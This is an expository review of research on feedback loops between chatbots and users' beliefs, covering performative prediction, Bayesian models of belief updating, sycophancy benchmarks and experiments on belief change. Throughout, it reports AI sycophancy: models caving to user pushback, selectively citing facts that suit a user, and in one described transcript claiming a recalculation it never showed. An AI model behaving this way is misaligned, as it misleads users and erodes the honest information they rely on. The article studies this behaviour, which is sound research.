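# Feedback loops between chatbots and their users' beliefs

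## Performative prediction and conversation: the basic ideas

A chatbot's answer depends partly on what the person asking already believes, because beliefs shape questions. The answer may then change the belief, and the changed belief shapes the next question. This feedback loop can move someone's beliefs toward the truth or away from it. A second, much slower loop arises because companies train new versions of their chatbots on text and ratings from people whom earlier versions have influenced. Research on both loops draws on the older study of forecasts that change what they forecast and on the mathematics, also older, of revising a belief on new evidence.

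### One doubt, two loops

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) explains its mathematical model of a chat with the example of a woman who tells a chatbot she is having doubts about the flu shot. In that day's news, a new study has found no link between vaccines and autism, and a child has had a severe allergic reaction after a flu shot. An impartial chatbot would mention one or the other at random. A sycophantic chatbot would mention the allergic reaction or invent a study that did find a link. *Sycophancy* here means a model's tendency to agree with or validate a user beyond what the evidence warrants. A chatbot can be sycophantic without lying, since the allergic reaction happened and a user who checked the story would find it accurate.

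The woman reads the reply, grows a little more doubtful, and asks what other reactions the shot has caused. In each round of Chandra and colleagues' model, the user voices an opinion, the chatbot gathers some relevant facts, it picks one to report, and the user revises her belief. This is the *conversation loop*, and one round can take less than a minute.

Now suppose she also clicks the thumbs-up button. Developers shape a chatbot's manner largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate the model's replies, developers fit a second model to predict those ratings, and they adjust the chatbot so that its replies get higher predicted ratings. Some raters are paid annotators who follow written instructions, and others are ordinary users, whose ratings, choices and usage signals are best called *user feedback*. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*,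 an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal. The company also tests candidate models on small groups of users and compares their ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. As Chandra and colleagues point out, people often rate agreeable replies highly and spend more time with agreeable chatbots, so this training can favour agreement even if nobody intended it.

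One click has little effect, but if many people's beliefs have drifted the same way and they all reward the replies that suit them, the next version of the model will give more such replies, including to people who had no doubts. This is the *retraining loop*, and each cycle takes weeks or months. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) describe how models learn human beliefs from data, reinforce them in conversation and then learn the reinforced beliefs again. They argue that the danger arises because developers mistakenly treat people's preferences as a source of truth that the model has not influenced, while users mistakenly treat the model as an objective third party.

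### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The retraining loop is a case of *performative prediction*, in which deploying a model changes the data or outcomes later used to judge it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) brought the idea into machine learning, which had mostly assumed that data stay the same whatever a model predicts. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language. A performative utterance, such as "I apologize", does something instead of describing something (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026).

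A prediction can make the predicted outcome more or less likely. When a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a clip, it displays the clip prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. When a navigation service predicts light traffic on a back road, it sends drivers there and the road fills up. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives both examples. Medicine has more serious ones. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies and the hospital's records count the prediction as correct. A model that flags patients likely to return to hospital makes its own predictions less accurate if the warning brings follow-up care that keeps them at home.

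Social scientists worried about this long before machine learning existed. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that reliable economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. The sociologist Robert Merton named the phenomenon in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He imagined a sound bank that fails because a false rumour of its insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money. In a footnote, he called the opposite case, where a prophecy prevents its own fulfilment, a "suicidal prophecy".

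Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in separate work on election forecasts that same year, answered Morgenstern. They showed that a published prediction can still come true after people react to it, provided the outcome varies continuously with the prediction. In an invented election, some voters like to back a winner, so a candidate's actual share of the vote is 30 points plus half the share that pollsters announce. If they announce 50%, the candidate gets 55%, but if they announce 60%, the candidate gets 60%. This makes 60 a *fixed point*, a state that the loop reproduces. It is also *attracting*, meaning that nearby states move toward it. Pollsters who start at 50 and keep announcing the latest result will go to 55, then 57.5, and onward to 60.

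Models that developers retrain have fixed points too. A *performatively stable model* is one that would stay the same if retrained on the data it induces. The *performative optimum* is instead the model with the lowest loss (average error) on the data it induces. Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin whose bias shifts toward whatever the model forecasts. With one choice of numbers in their formulas, the stable model forecasts a 75% chance of the likelier side, and that side comes up 75% of the time. The optimum forecasts 83%, but the likelier side comes up only 77% of the time. Despite this mismatch, the optimum has a smaller average squared error because its forecasts make the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing error by making outcomes easier to predict *steering*, as opposed to *learning*.

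This literature has only recently begun to cover chatbots. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) lists them among the systems whose predictions people react to. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) extends the framework to language-model systems that help generate their own later training data.

### A forecast can come true, but a false belief about a vaccine stays false

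The analogy with self-fulfilling prophecy fails in one important way, because the chatbot's reply changes what the woman believes, and perhaps whether she gets the shot, but not how often the shot causes allergic reactions. Merton observed that a rumour about a bank can ruin the bank, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet does nothing to its orbit. Vaccine safety is like the comet's orbit in this respect. The depositors' false belief becomes true, but the woman's mild doubt may grow into a strong conviction while remaining wrong throughout.

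The reply does change the woman's next message and her rating, which a chatbot's training tends to measure. So a model can predict her approval perfectly and please her every time while both its reply and her belief are false. A settled state of this kind is called a *false fixed point*, meaning a fixed point at which a user or a whole population holds a false belief. Relatedly, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the incoming data at a stable point give no grounds for preferring a different model.

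Even when a forecast changes the outcome, its accuracy is weak evidence that the model has learned anything useful. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that it is always possible to efficiently find predictions that match the outcomes they cause, however people react, but that such predictions may explain none of the variation in those outcomes.

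In some conversations, a chatbot's claim can help make itself true, as a prediction that a bank will fail can. If a chatbot agrees that a user's sister resents her, and the user turns cold, the sister may come to resent her. Chandra and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues exclude such cases from their models, in which the fact stays fixed and only beliefs change. That assumption is somewhat reassuring, because accurate evidence remains available outside the chat. A user misled about a vaccine, for example, can still consult trial data or a family doctor with experience of it. A depositor whose bank has collapsed can't find evidence that the prediction was wrong, because it has come true.

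### How a rational user revises a belief

Most formal models of the conversation loop are built to study what goes wrong even when the user learns in an ideal way, by Bayesian updating. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 20% belief that the vaccine is dangerous means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A Bayesian multiplies the odds by the *likelihood ratio* of any new evidence, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Many models use the logarithm of the odds, because each piece of evidence then adds to it or subtracts from it.

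In the simulations of Chandra and colleagues, each piece of evidence points the right way with probability 3/5 and the wrong way with probability 2/5, so an item that suggests danger multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5. If the woman starts with a 20% belief that there is danger, one such item raises it to 27%, four raise it to 56%, and fifteen raise it past 99%. Her reasoning is rational, because fifteen items chosen at random that all pointed to danger would give her good reason to worry.

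Her mistake is to treat the items as a random selection. She should use the likelihood ratio for the *reply*, which depends on how the chatbot chose it. If the chatbot would have produced a frightening story whether or not the vaccine was safe, the story is equally probable either way, so the ratio is 1 and her belief should not change. In the formal models, a *naive user* takes replies as impartial evidence, while an *informed user* allows for sycophancy. This is harder than it may seem, because the informed user has to work out how sycophantic the chatbot is from the same replies she is trying to learn from.

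### A worked example: mirroring slows learning

A chatbot can echo its users without trapping them in their errors, as a small calculation shows. The numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody has fitted the calculation to real conversations.

Let *T* be the true number of severe reactions per million doses and *b* the number the user believes. The chatbot's reply *m* is a blend of the two, where *s* is the degree of mirroring:

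m = (1 − s)T + sb

The user then moves part of the way toward the reply, giving it weight *u*:

new b = (1 − u)b + um

Putting the first line into the second and subtracting *T* from both sides gives the new error:

new b − T = [1 − u(1 − s)] × (b − T)

The factor in square brackets is the *feedback strength*, the share of a change in belief that remains after one round of the loop. Suppose the true rate is 10 reactions per million, the user believes it is 110, and *u* is 0.5. With mirroring of 0.8, the chatbot replies 90 and the user moves to 100, so the error falls from 100 to 90. Each later round also multiplies the error by 0.9.

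| Mirroring (s) | Share of error left after one round | Rounds to remove 90% of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 22 |
| 0.95 | 0.975 | 91 |
| 1 | 1 | never |

As long as each reply contains some of the truth, the truth is the only fixed point, and it is attracting. Heavy mirroring only delays convergence, but the delay does real harm because few people will ask about a flu shot ninety times. Hardt studies retraining with an equation of the same form, in which the *stable signal*, a part of the data that does not depend on the model, plays the role of *T*.

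The last row differs from the others because at *s* = 1 the reply repeats the user's own figure. Every belief, true or false, is therefore a fixed point, and the user stays where she started. None of these fixed points is attracting.

### What it takes to settle on a false belief

A false fixed point therefore requires more than partial mirroring. One can arise in the extreme case in the table, where the user gets no independent evidence. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analyse a richer version, in which the chatbot offers fresh examples but draws all of them from the user's own hypothesis. Averaged over many users, beliefs come no closer to the truth, but each user grows more certain because every example looks like confirmation. The one-number example cannot show this growing certainty because it tracks only what the user believes,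 not how sure she is.

Biased evidence does more damage, and mirroring amplifies the bias. Suppose that, on top of the mirroring of 0.8, every reply overstates the risk by 10 reactions per million. The user's error then settles at 10/(1 − 0.8), or 50 reactions per million, which is five times the bias in any single reply. This false fixed point is attracting, so a user who starts with exactly the right figure drifts to the same error as one who starts with a wild overestimate.

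A chatbot can also amplify the user's error by replying with a more extreme version of it. If each reply exaggerates her error by a fifth, the feedback strength rises to 1.1 and the error doubles in a little over seven rounds. In a linear model the error would grow forever, but a real belief cannot pass certainty, so the growth has to level off, and the user may end up confident in a falsehood. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) models sycophantic conversation with the mathematics of self-reinforcing physical systems, where positive feedback can create additional attracting states and small random fluctuations can grow rapidly.

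Finally, a user may count the same evidence twice. If a chatbot rephrases her opinion and she mistakes it for a second opinion, she becomes more confident than she should be and so gives less weight to what she hears next. If the weight *u* in the example starts at 0.5 and halves after every round, the error of 100 never falls below about 81, even though each reply still contains some truth. Qiu and colleagues base their account of shared false beliefs on double counting across a whole population. The model learns from its users, and each user then hears their own views repeated as if they came from an independent source.

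## From belief to reply: how a user's opinion shapes what the model says

The woman with doubts about the flu shot could bring them into a chat by stating an opinion ("I think the flu shot is dangerous"), asking a leading question ("Why does nobody talk about the side effects?"), or typing a query that contains no opinion but covers only one side ("flu shot allergic reactions"). Most experiments on chatbots use stated opinions because they are easy to vary. But people often reveal their beliefs without stating them, and may not notice.

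### One-sided questions

People tend to test an idea by asking about cases that would fit it, a habit psychologists call the *positive test strategy*. In a 1960 experiment, Peter Wason gave participants the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to discover the rule. Someone who suspected "even numbers going up by two" would typically propose 8-10-12, learn that it fit, and grow more confident. But the actual rule was "increasing numbers", so 8-10-12 fit both rules. Proposing 1-2-3 would have exposed the mistake.

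The strategy is often sensible. Batista and Griffiths point to earlier research showing that it is close to the most efficient way to search for something rare. But it misleads when the hypothesis is a special case of the truth, because then every positive test succeeds. Asking about allergic reactions to the flu shot has a similar weakness. Even a very safe vaccine causes a few, so the search will find some.

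*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 experiments on this habit, with 9,906 participants. In one, 768 people rated their beliefs on topics such as caffeine, nuclear energy and bitcoin, then wrote search terms to learn more. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis judged which way, if any, each term leaned. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned one way or the other, and these tended to match what the writer already believed. The correlations were weak, from 0.13 to 0.24. The correlation rose to 0.34 when 713 other people each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of them said they had picked their words to confirm a belief, and leaving them out barely changed the result.

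To test whether the wording of a search affects beliefs, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 1,658 people to search Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards the two groups' beliefs differed by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations, depending on the topic. The phrases alone do not seem to explain this, because the beliefs of another 251 people did not differ when they saw identical, balanced results under different search terms. The researchers also showed 774 people answers from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to the same kinds of query. The gaps in belief were about half a standard deviation for gas prices, crime and nuclear energy, even though the answers acknowledged the opposing view.

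The effect was smaller when people searched in their own words. In an experiment on caffeine with 751 people, some wrote their own search terms and the rest searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks". Each extra point of prior belief predicted 0.64 of a point of later belief among people who wrote their own terms, and 0.55 among the rest. The direction of people's search terms accounted for only about 0.045 of that 0.64, so most of the persistence had other causes. In a smaller study, a second search did not weaken the link between prior and later beliefs.

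A chatbot can reflect its users' beliefs back to them without being sycophantic, even if it ignores their opinions completely, because those beliefs prompt the questions it answers. For example, anyone who asks for the risks of caffeine will get a list of risks, whatever they believe.

### Counting changed answers

In the most common test of sycophancy, researchers ask a model a question, object to its answer, and ask again. The share of answers that change is the *flip rate*. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes *regressive* sycophancy, where a correct answer becomes incorrect, from *progressive* sycophancy, where an incorrect answer becomes correct. Older figures can include both kinds. SycEval, a 2025 benchmark of medical and mathematical questions, is known for finding sycophancy in 58.2% of cases, but Batista and Griffiths report that models went from a right answer to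 a wrong one in only 14.7%.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) reports more recent figures, from about 760,000 tests on eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each test replays a short transcript of a question, the model's own earlier answer, one scripted line from the user and a request for a final answer. A matching test leaves out the user's line, because models sometimes change their answers for no apparent reason. The line's effect is the rate at which models change their answers with it minus the rate without it.

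One set of questions is about whether the narrator of a very short story did something morally wrong or acceptable. The table shows the effect, in percentage points, of a user stating the opposite view with increasing confidence.

| Model | "I lean toward thinking…" | "I'm fairly confident…" | "I'm certain…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 25.8 | 31.2 |
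| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.7 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.6 | 14.4 | 10.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 25.2 | 39.8 | 21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 16.2 | 18.1 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 11.5 | 14.4 | 15.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 9.0 | 13.0 | 14.9 |

The eleventh model, GPT-6 Astra, changed its usual answer only twice in 24,000 replays, counting every wording and answer format. Some current models almost never change their answers, while others from the same companies do so a quarter of the time or more. More confident users don't always have more influence. Haiku 4.5 changed its answer most often when the user was the most hesitant.

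The effect also depends on the kind of pushback. When users objected without offering a view ("I don't think your answer is right"), Sonnet 5 moved by only 4 points but Sonnet 4.6 moved by 15, reversing their order in the table. Across ten of the models, the ranking under stated opinions was essentially uncorrelated with the ranking under bare objections. The figures for stated opinions are more relevant to the conversation loop, because a stated opinion gives the model a specific belief to repeat back to the user.

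Models changed their answers much more on questions they were unsure about. Huang and Zhang asked each question 21 times beforehand to see how often a model's answers differed. On the ten stories where Sonnet 5's answers were most divided, a fairly confident user shifted them by 92 points. Consistent answers could also change. In one story, the narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it. Sonnet 5 called this acceptable all 21 times, then called it wrong after the user disagreed in one sentence.

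Moral stories have no agreed answers, so Huang and Zhang also gave six of the models an arithmetic task, tracking two counters through many steps. On this task, models with the same flip rate can behave in opposite ways. Under most of the polite challenges, Sonnet 4.6 recalculated in 70% to 91% of replies, and the great majority of those replies ended on the correct side. Haiku 4.5 mostly gave in without showing any work, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones. In one transcript it announced a careful recalculation, showed none, and gave a new wrong number that supported the user.

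Nine of the eleven models ran with reasoning off or nearly off, so people who use them with reasoning on may see different rates.

### Agreement without a changed answer

A flip rate can only detect sycophancy after the model has given an answer. In many conversations, the user states an opinion first, and the model's first answer already reflects it. One way to detect this is to ask the same question twice, stating opposite opinions, and check whether the model agrees both times.

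*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) applies this test to a model prompted to act as a casual friend. The model agreed with nearly everyone who preferred cats and nearly everyone who preferred dogs. On the shape of the earth, it always agreed with one side and never with the other, and on climate change it agreed with one side 95% of the time and the other 6%. On sugar, it agreed with 90% of messages on one side and 74% on the other, although the question is partly factual. Sycophancy about cats is harmless, but the conversation loop depends on questions like the one about sugar, where users can be wrong about a fact and the model often agrees with them anyway.

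In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) labelled the claims in 3,298 test messages before grading the replies, because agreement is only a fault when the user is wrong or has too little evidence. They counted a reply as *inappropriate agreement* if the model failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. Without any information about the user, 14 models did this at rates from 0.2% to 48%. On average, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages that signalled little openness to disagreement, compared with 14% of messages that signalled a lot, so they may be least likely to correct the users who most need it.

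These tests also miss the form of sycophancy in Chandra and colleagues' example, where the chatbot states only true facts but picks the ones that suit the user. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, looked for it in about 10,000 conversations with 1,500 people. Participants faced decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, and said which way they leaned before consulting a chatbot. The standard chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. It significantly favoured the user's side in 23 of the 30 tasks and the other side in one.

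To see whether this was typical, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the tasks' opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. The chatbot in their experiment was about as sycophantic as the average model, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. The ratio of 1.63 to 1 means that about 38% of the chatbot's arguments still went against the user.

The worked example in the previous section gave a chatbot a constant degree of mirroring, *s*. These measurements suggest that a real model's mirroring varies with the topic, the user's wording, and the model's initial confidence.

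### When the user's opinion is evidence

A model can move toward a user's view without being sycophantic, because the user's opinion can be evidence. For example, a patient who suspects that the flu shot caused her rash may have noticed something she did not mention. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) try to separate reasonable updating from deference by comparing a model's answers with what Bayes' rule would predict and with the model's reaction to somebody else's opinion.

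They first ask the model for several probabilities in separate prompts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the question is whether the shot caused the rash, and the evidence is that the rash appeared within an hour. The model puts the chance that the shot was to blame at 20% before hearing about the timing. It estimates that a rash would appear this quickly 60% of the time if the shot caused it and 10% of the time if something else did. Bayes' rule then gives

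(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 60%

This figure is the answer that the model's own estimates imply and need not be medically correct, so Atwell and colleagues can study moral and other questions that have no agreed answer. Next they ask the model directly for the probability given the evidence, using three versions of the prompt. The first contains no opinion, the second attributes a belief to a third person, and the third replaces that person with "I".

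| Opinion in the prompt | Model's answer | Log-odds | Distance from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 0.62 | 5 points |
| "Maria believes it was the shot" | 70% | 0.85 | 10 points |
| "I believe it was the shot" | 84% | 1.66 | 24 points |

*BASIL* uses two measures. The descriptive measure is the change in log-odds. Here the total change is 1.04, of which 0.23 is a response to hearing anyone's opinion. The other 0.81 appears only when the opinion is the user's, and counts as sycophancy. The normative measure is the change in error, where error is the distance from the Bayesian answer, calculated as a root mean square over many cases. In this single case, the user's opinion raises the error from 5 points to 24.

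Atwell and colleagues tested six models on forecasting how conversations would end, judging whether actions were moral, and judging whether behaviour was acceptable in a given culture. Every model's answers shifted more when the user said "I believe" than when the belief was a third person's. The extra shift in log-odds ranged from 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 (multiplying the odds by 1.07) to 1.16 for the tiny Llama 3.2 1B (more than tripling them). For GPT-4o mini, about four fifths of the total shift also occurred when the opinion was a third person's. Without that comparison, the whole shift would have looked like sycophancy.

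By this standard, sycophancy increased the error when a model had already overreacted to the evidence and generally reduced it when the model had underreacted. If the model in the example had answered 40% without seeing the user's opinion and 55% after seeing it, sycophancy would have brought it closer to 60% by accident. For GPT-4o mini, the two effects were about equal, at roughly 10 points each, and the overall change in error was close to zero.

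The third-person comparison treats a user's opinion as worth no more than a stranger's, but the patient has seen her own rash and Maria may not have. If patients were twice as likely to suspect the shot when it was the cause as when it wasn't, her opinion should double the odds from 1.5 to 3, making the right answer 75%. The model's 84% would still be too high, but by 9 points instead of 24. The normative measure's Bayesian answer also leaves out any information the opinion carries. *BASIL* is therefore most convincing on questions where the user has no special knowledge, such as whether vaccines cause autism.

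### Memory, long conversations and repetition

The tests described so far mostly use short exchanges with no history. In ordinary use, a chatbot may have access to weeks of earlier conversation or to a stored profile of the user. A belief recorded in the profile can affect later replies even if the user never repeats it.

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real chats from 38 American college students, who sent an average of 90 messages each. They gave models these histories, or profiles drawn from them, and posed personal dilemmas from an internet forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Adding a profile made Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% more likely to take the writer's side, Claude Sonnet 4 33% more likely and GPT-4.1 mini 16% more likely. The profile made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout,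 but the full history did. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either.

Jain and colleagues also asked the students whether explanations of political topics reflected their own views. The explanations moved toward a student's politics only when the model could work out those politics from the chats. GPT-4.1 mini worked them out at least somewhat accurately for 71% of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. Personalisation therefore lets a user's beliefs affect the reply even when the question is neutral.

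Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried to separate the effect of personal information from the effect of length. They wrote test messages to suit particular fictional users and placed different material before each message. A one-paragraph profile of the user a message was written for raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose in all 14 models, by only 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6 but by 21 points in GPT-4o mini. A profile of a different user had little effect. Length alone did not raise the rate either, since a conversation of 32,000 tokens (word fragments) about mathematics, science and coding lowered it by 1.5 points.

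Long conversations with personal content raised it by about 2 points, even when they came from a different fictional user. Putting such a conversation, or the technical one, between the profile and the question reduced the profile's effect to between 2 and 4 points. This may be because the profile was further from the question or because the personal conversation already contained much of the same information.

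The two studies got different results for impersonal context. Jain and colleagues found that artificial conversations unrelated to the user made Llama 4 Scout 15% more agreeable and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9% more so, whereas the technical material in the later study slightly reduced agreement. The content of the filler may explain the difference, because a long run of exact questions and answers could make a model's replies more exact. In both studies, information about the user usually affected agreement more than the amount of text did. Neither study shows how often this happens in deployed products, where stored memories may be sparse or out of date.

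*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that three models changed more of their answers when a user stated a wrong opinion over several rounds than when the user stated it once. The experiment used multiple-choice questions that the models reliably answered correctly, even with the options swapped.

Repeating a claim enough times will not change every answer, as Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove for a simple case in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*. Their prompt consists of a question, a claim about the answer copied word for word any number of times, and a cue to reply. Language models combine earlier text through attention, which takes a weighted average. As the copies multiply, they come to dominate that average, but because they are identical, it settles at a fixed value instead of growing without limit. Hu and colleagues show that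 the weights depend on distance in a way that keeps them within bounds, so the average converges in the model's first layer. They then extend the argument through each later layer to the output.

The model's preference between its original answer and the repeated one therefore approaches a limit that depends on the question. Enough copies will produce a lasting switch if the limit favours the repeated answer, but no number will if it favours the original. The proof assumes an unlimited context window, but Hu and colleagues also tested six small open models with up to 1,000 copies. When they used their estimate of the limit to predict whether the preferred answer would change, they were right about 80% to 86% of the time, averaged across the models.

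This gives some protection against a user who only repeats a claim, but not against one who rephrases it, adds new details or offers arguments, as people do in real conversations. The models also aren't Bayesian. An ideal reasoner would give no weight to a second identical copy of a claim, but some of these models did change their answers after many copies.

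## From reply to belief: how far answers move the people who read them

A chatbot that tilts its replies toward a user's opinion sustains a feedback loop only if those replies change what the user believes. Researchers have tested this on well over ten thousand people, usually by randomly assigning them to chatbots with different instructions and comparing their beliefs afterwards. The measured changes range from almost nothing to very large, and much of the variation depends on what researchers compared the agreeable chatbot with.

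### Guessing a rule with a chatbot's help

Most of these experiments concern opinions, which have no agreed right answer. Batista and Griffiths used a task with a right answer, a version of Wason's 2-4-6 game whose hidden rule was "all three numbers are even". They recruited 557 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Everyone first saw 2-4-6, typed a guess at the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be right. A chatbot running GPT-5.1 then supplied a new sequence and the participant guessed again, for three rounds in all. The median participant finished in 5.4 minutes.

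There were five versions of the chatbot, and each participant met one.

| Chatbot | Instructions | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Show even-number sequences from a fixed random list | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Show sequences that break the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Praise the participant's thinking (nothing about sequences) | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Show sequences that fit the participant's guess | 8.4% |
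| Default | Run the game (nothing about sequences) | 5.9% |

By contrast, confidence fell between the first and last rounds by an average of 57 points with random sequences and 21 with disconfirming ones, but rose by 5 with the default chatbot and almost 10 with the confirming one. The default chatbot left people slightly surer of their answers, about 94% of which were wrong. Accurate examples were enough to do this, because a sequence such as 8-10-12 fits both the true rule and the guess "numbers going up by two".

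Some of the comparisons are weaker than they appear in the table. Batista and Griffiths predicted that fewer people would find the rule with confirming sequences than with disconfirming ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The default chatbot did significantly worse than the disconfirming one only on a one-sided test (p = 0.043). The default and confirming chatbots did not differ significantly in discovery or confidence, and they met the criteria for equivalence in a further test. However, the equivalence margin for discovery was 11.9 percentage points, twice the default chatbot's success rate. The 24-point gap between default and random was highly significant, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

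More people also dropped out of the random condition, where 16.1% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming condition, perhaps because seeing their guesses fail was frustrating. These dropouts are too few to explain the main result. If a sixth of the random group had left and none of them would have found the rule, the group's success rate would fall only to about 25%. Counting every missing rating as no change would shrink the drop in confidence from 57 points to about 48.

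Surprisingly, random sequences helped twice as many people as sequences chosen to prove them wrong. This may be because a sequence such as 2-8-14 contradicts the guess "going up by two" but still suggests that the numbers must go up, whereas random sequences can go down.

The game has low stakes, and participants came to it with no strong beliefs. Their only evidence was what the chatbot showed them. Someone asking about a vaccine has a stronger prior opinion and can look for evidence elsewhere.

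### Agreement compared with what?

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) covers subjects on which people do have firm opinions. It reports three experiments with 3,285 Americans in total. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 people had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to affirm their views, another with one that questioned their views, and a third with an unprompted one. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

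The affirming chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the questioning ones made them less so. The unprompted chatbots, which are closer to what most people use, had no effect on attitudes, as Conlon and Schwardmann point out.

In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues tested which part of sycophancy matters. They gave 1,183 people chatbots that used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. Some chatbots supplied facts on one side, while others validated or disagreed with people without giving facts. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in extremity and certainty, while validation accounted for most of the enjoyment. This fits the number game, in which a biased choice of true examples was enough to mislead people. It also means that a chatbot could stop flattering people and still have most of its effect on their beliefs.

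Personal quarrels are another common subject. For *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, about 1,600 people imagined being in a dispute in which an internet forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read one reply that endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

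After the live chat, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than people who had talked to the critical one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or make changes. The gaps were larger in the imagined disputes, at 1.5 to 2 points for being right and 1 to 1.5 for making amends. When participants in the imagined disputes wrote a message to the other person, 50% of those who had read the sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read the critical one. Neither a warmer tone nor telling people that the reply came from a human significantly changed these judgments.

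These gaps are between people who were told "you were right" and people who were told "you were wrong". Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because readers tended to take neutral replies as mild approval. Criticism may therefore account for much of the gaps. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, built a neutral chatbot by having a second model remove any validating language. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic version did not lead participants to blame the other person more, or to consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. Blaming the other person is not quite the same as feeling in the right, so both results can hold. But the comparison suggests that agreement by itself has a smaller effect than the contrast between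 agreement and criticism.

### Sycophantic advice can still correct people

Conlon and Schwardmann compared decisions made with and without a chatbot, which is the comparison that matters most for someone deciding whether to consult one. In their experiment on investing, giving and other decisions, participants said which way they leaned, then made some choices straight away and others after a chat of up to four minutes. If sycophancy pushes people further the way they already lean, those who lean in opposite directions should end up further apart after chatting.

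They ended up closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much people differ to begin with, and a shift of 0.2 takes an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Ten of the thirty tasks showed at least marginally significant convergence, and one showed marginally significant divergence. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields for predictions, and 82% expected the chatbot to move people further apart.

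Sycophancy still had an effect. A second chatbot, instructed to help participants feel confident in their leaning, removed almost all of the convergence, but it did not push people significantly further apart than they were without any chat.

In tasks with a correct answer, the default chatbot made people more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. In the number game, a default chatbot from the same company seemed to make people less accurate, probably because less independent information reached them. Every example in the game could fit the player's wrong guess. In Conlon and Schwardmann's conversations, over a third of the arguments went against the user's leaning, and the chatbot also supplied relevant facts. Convergence was greater when the chatbot voiced more opposing arguments and stated more facts. In terms of the earlier worked example, its replies mirrored the user but still contained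 some of the truth.

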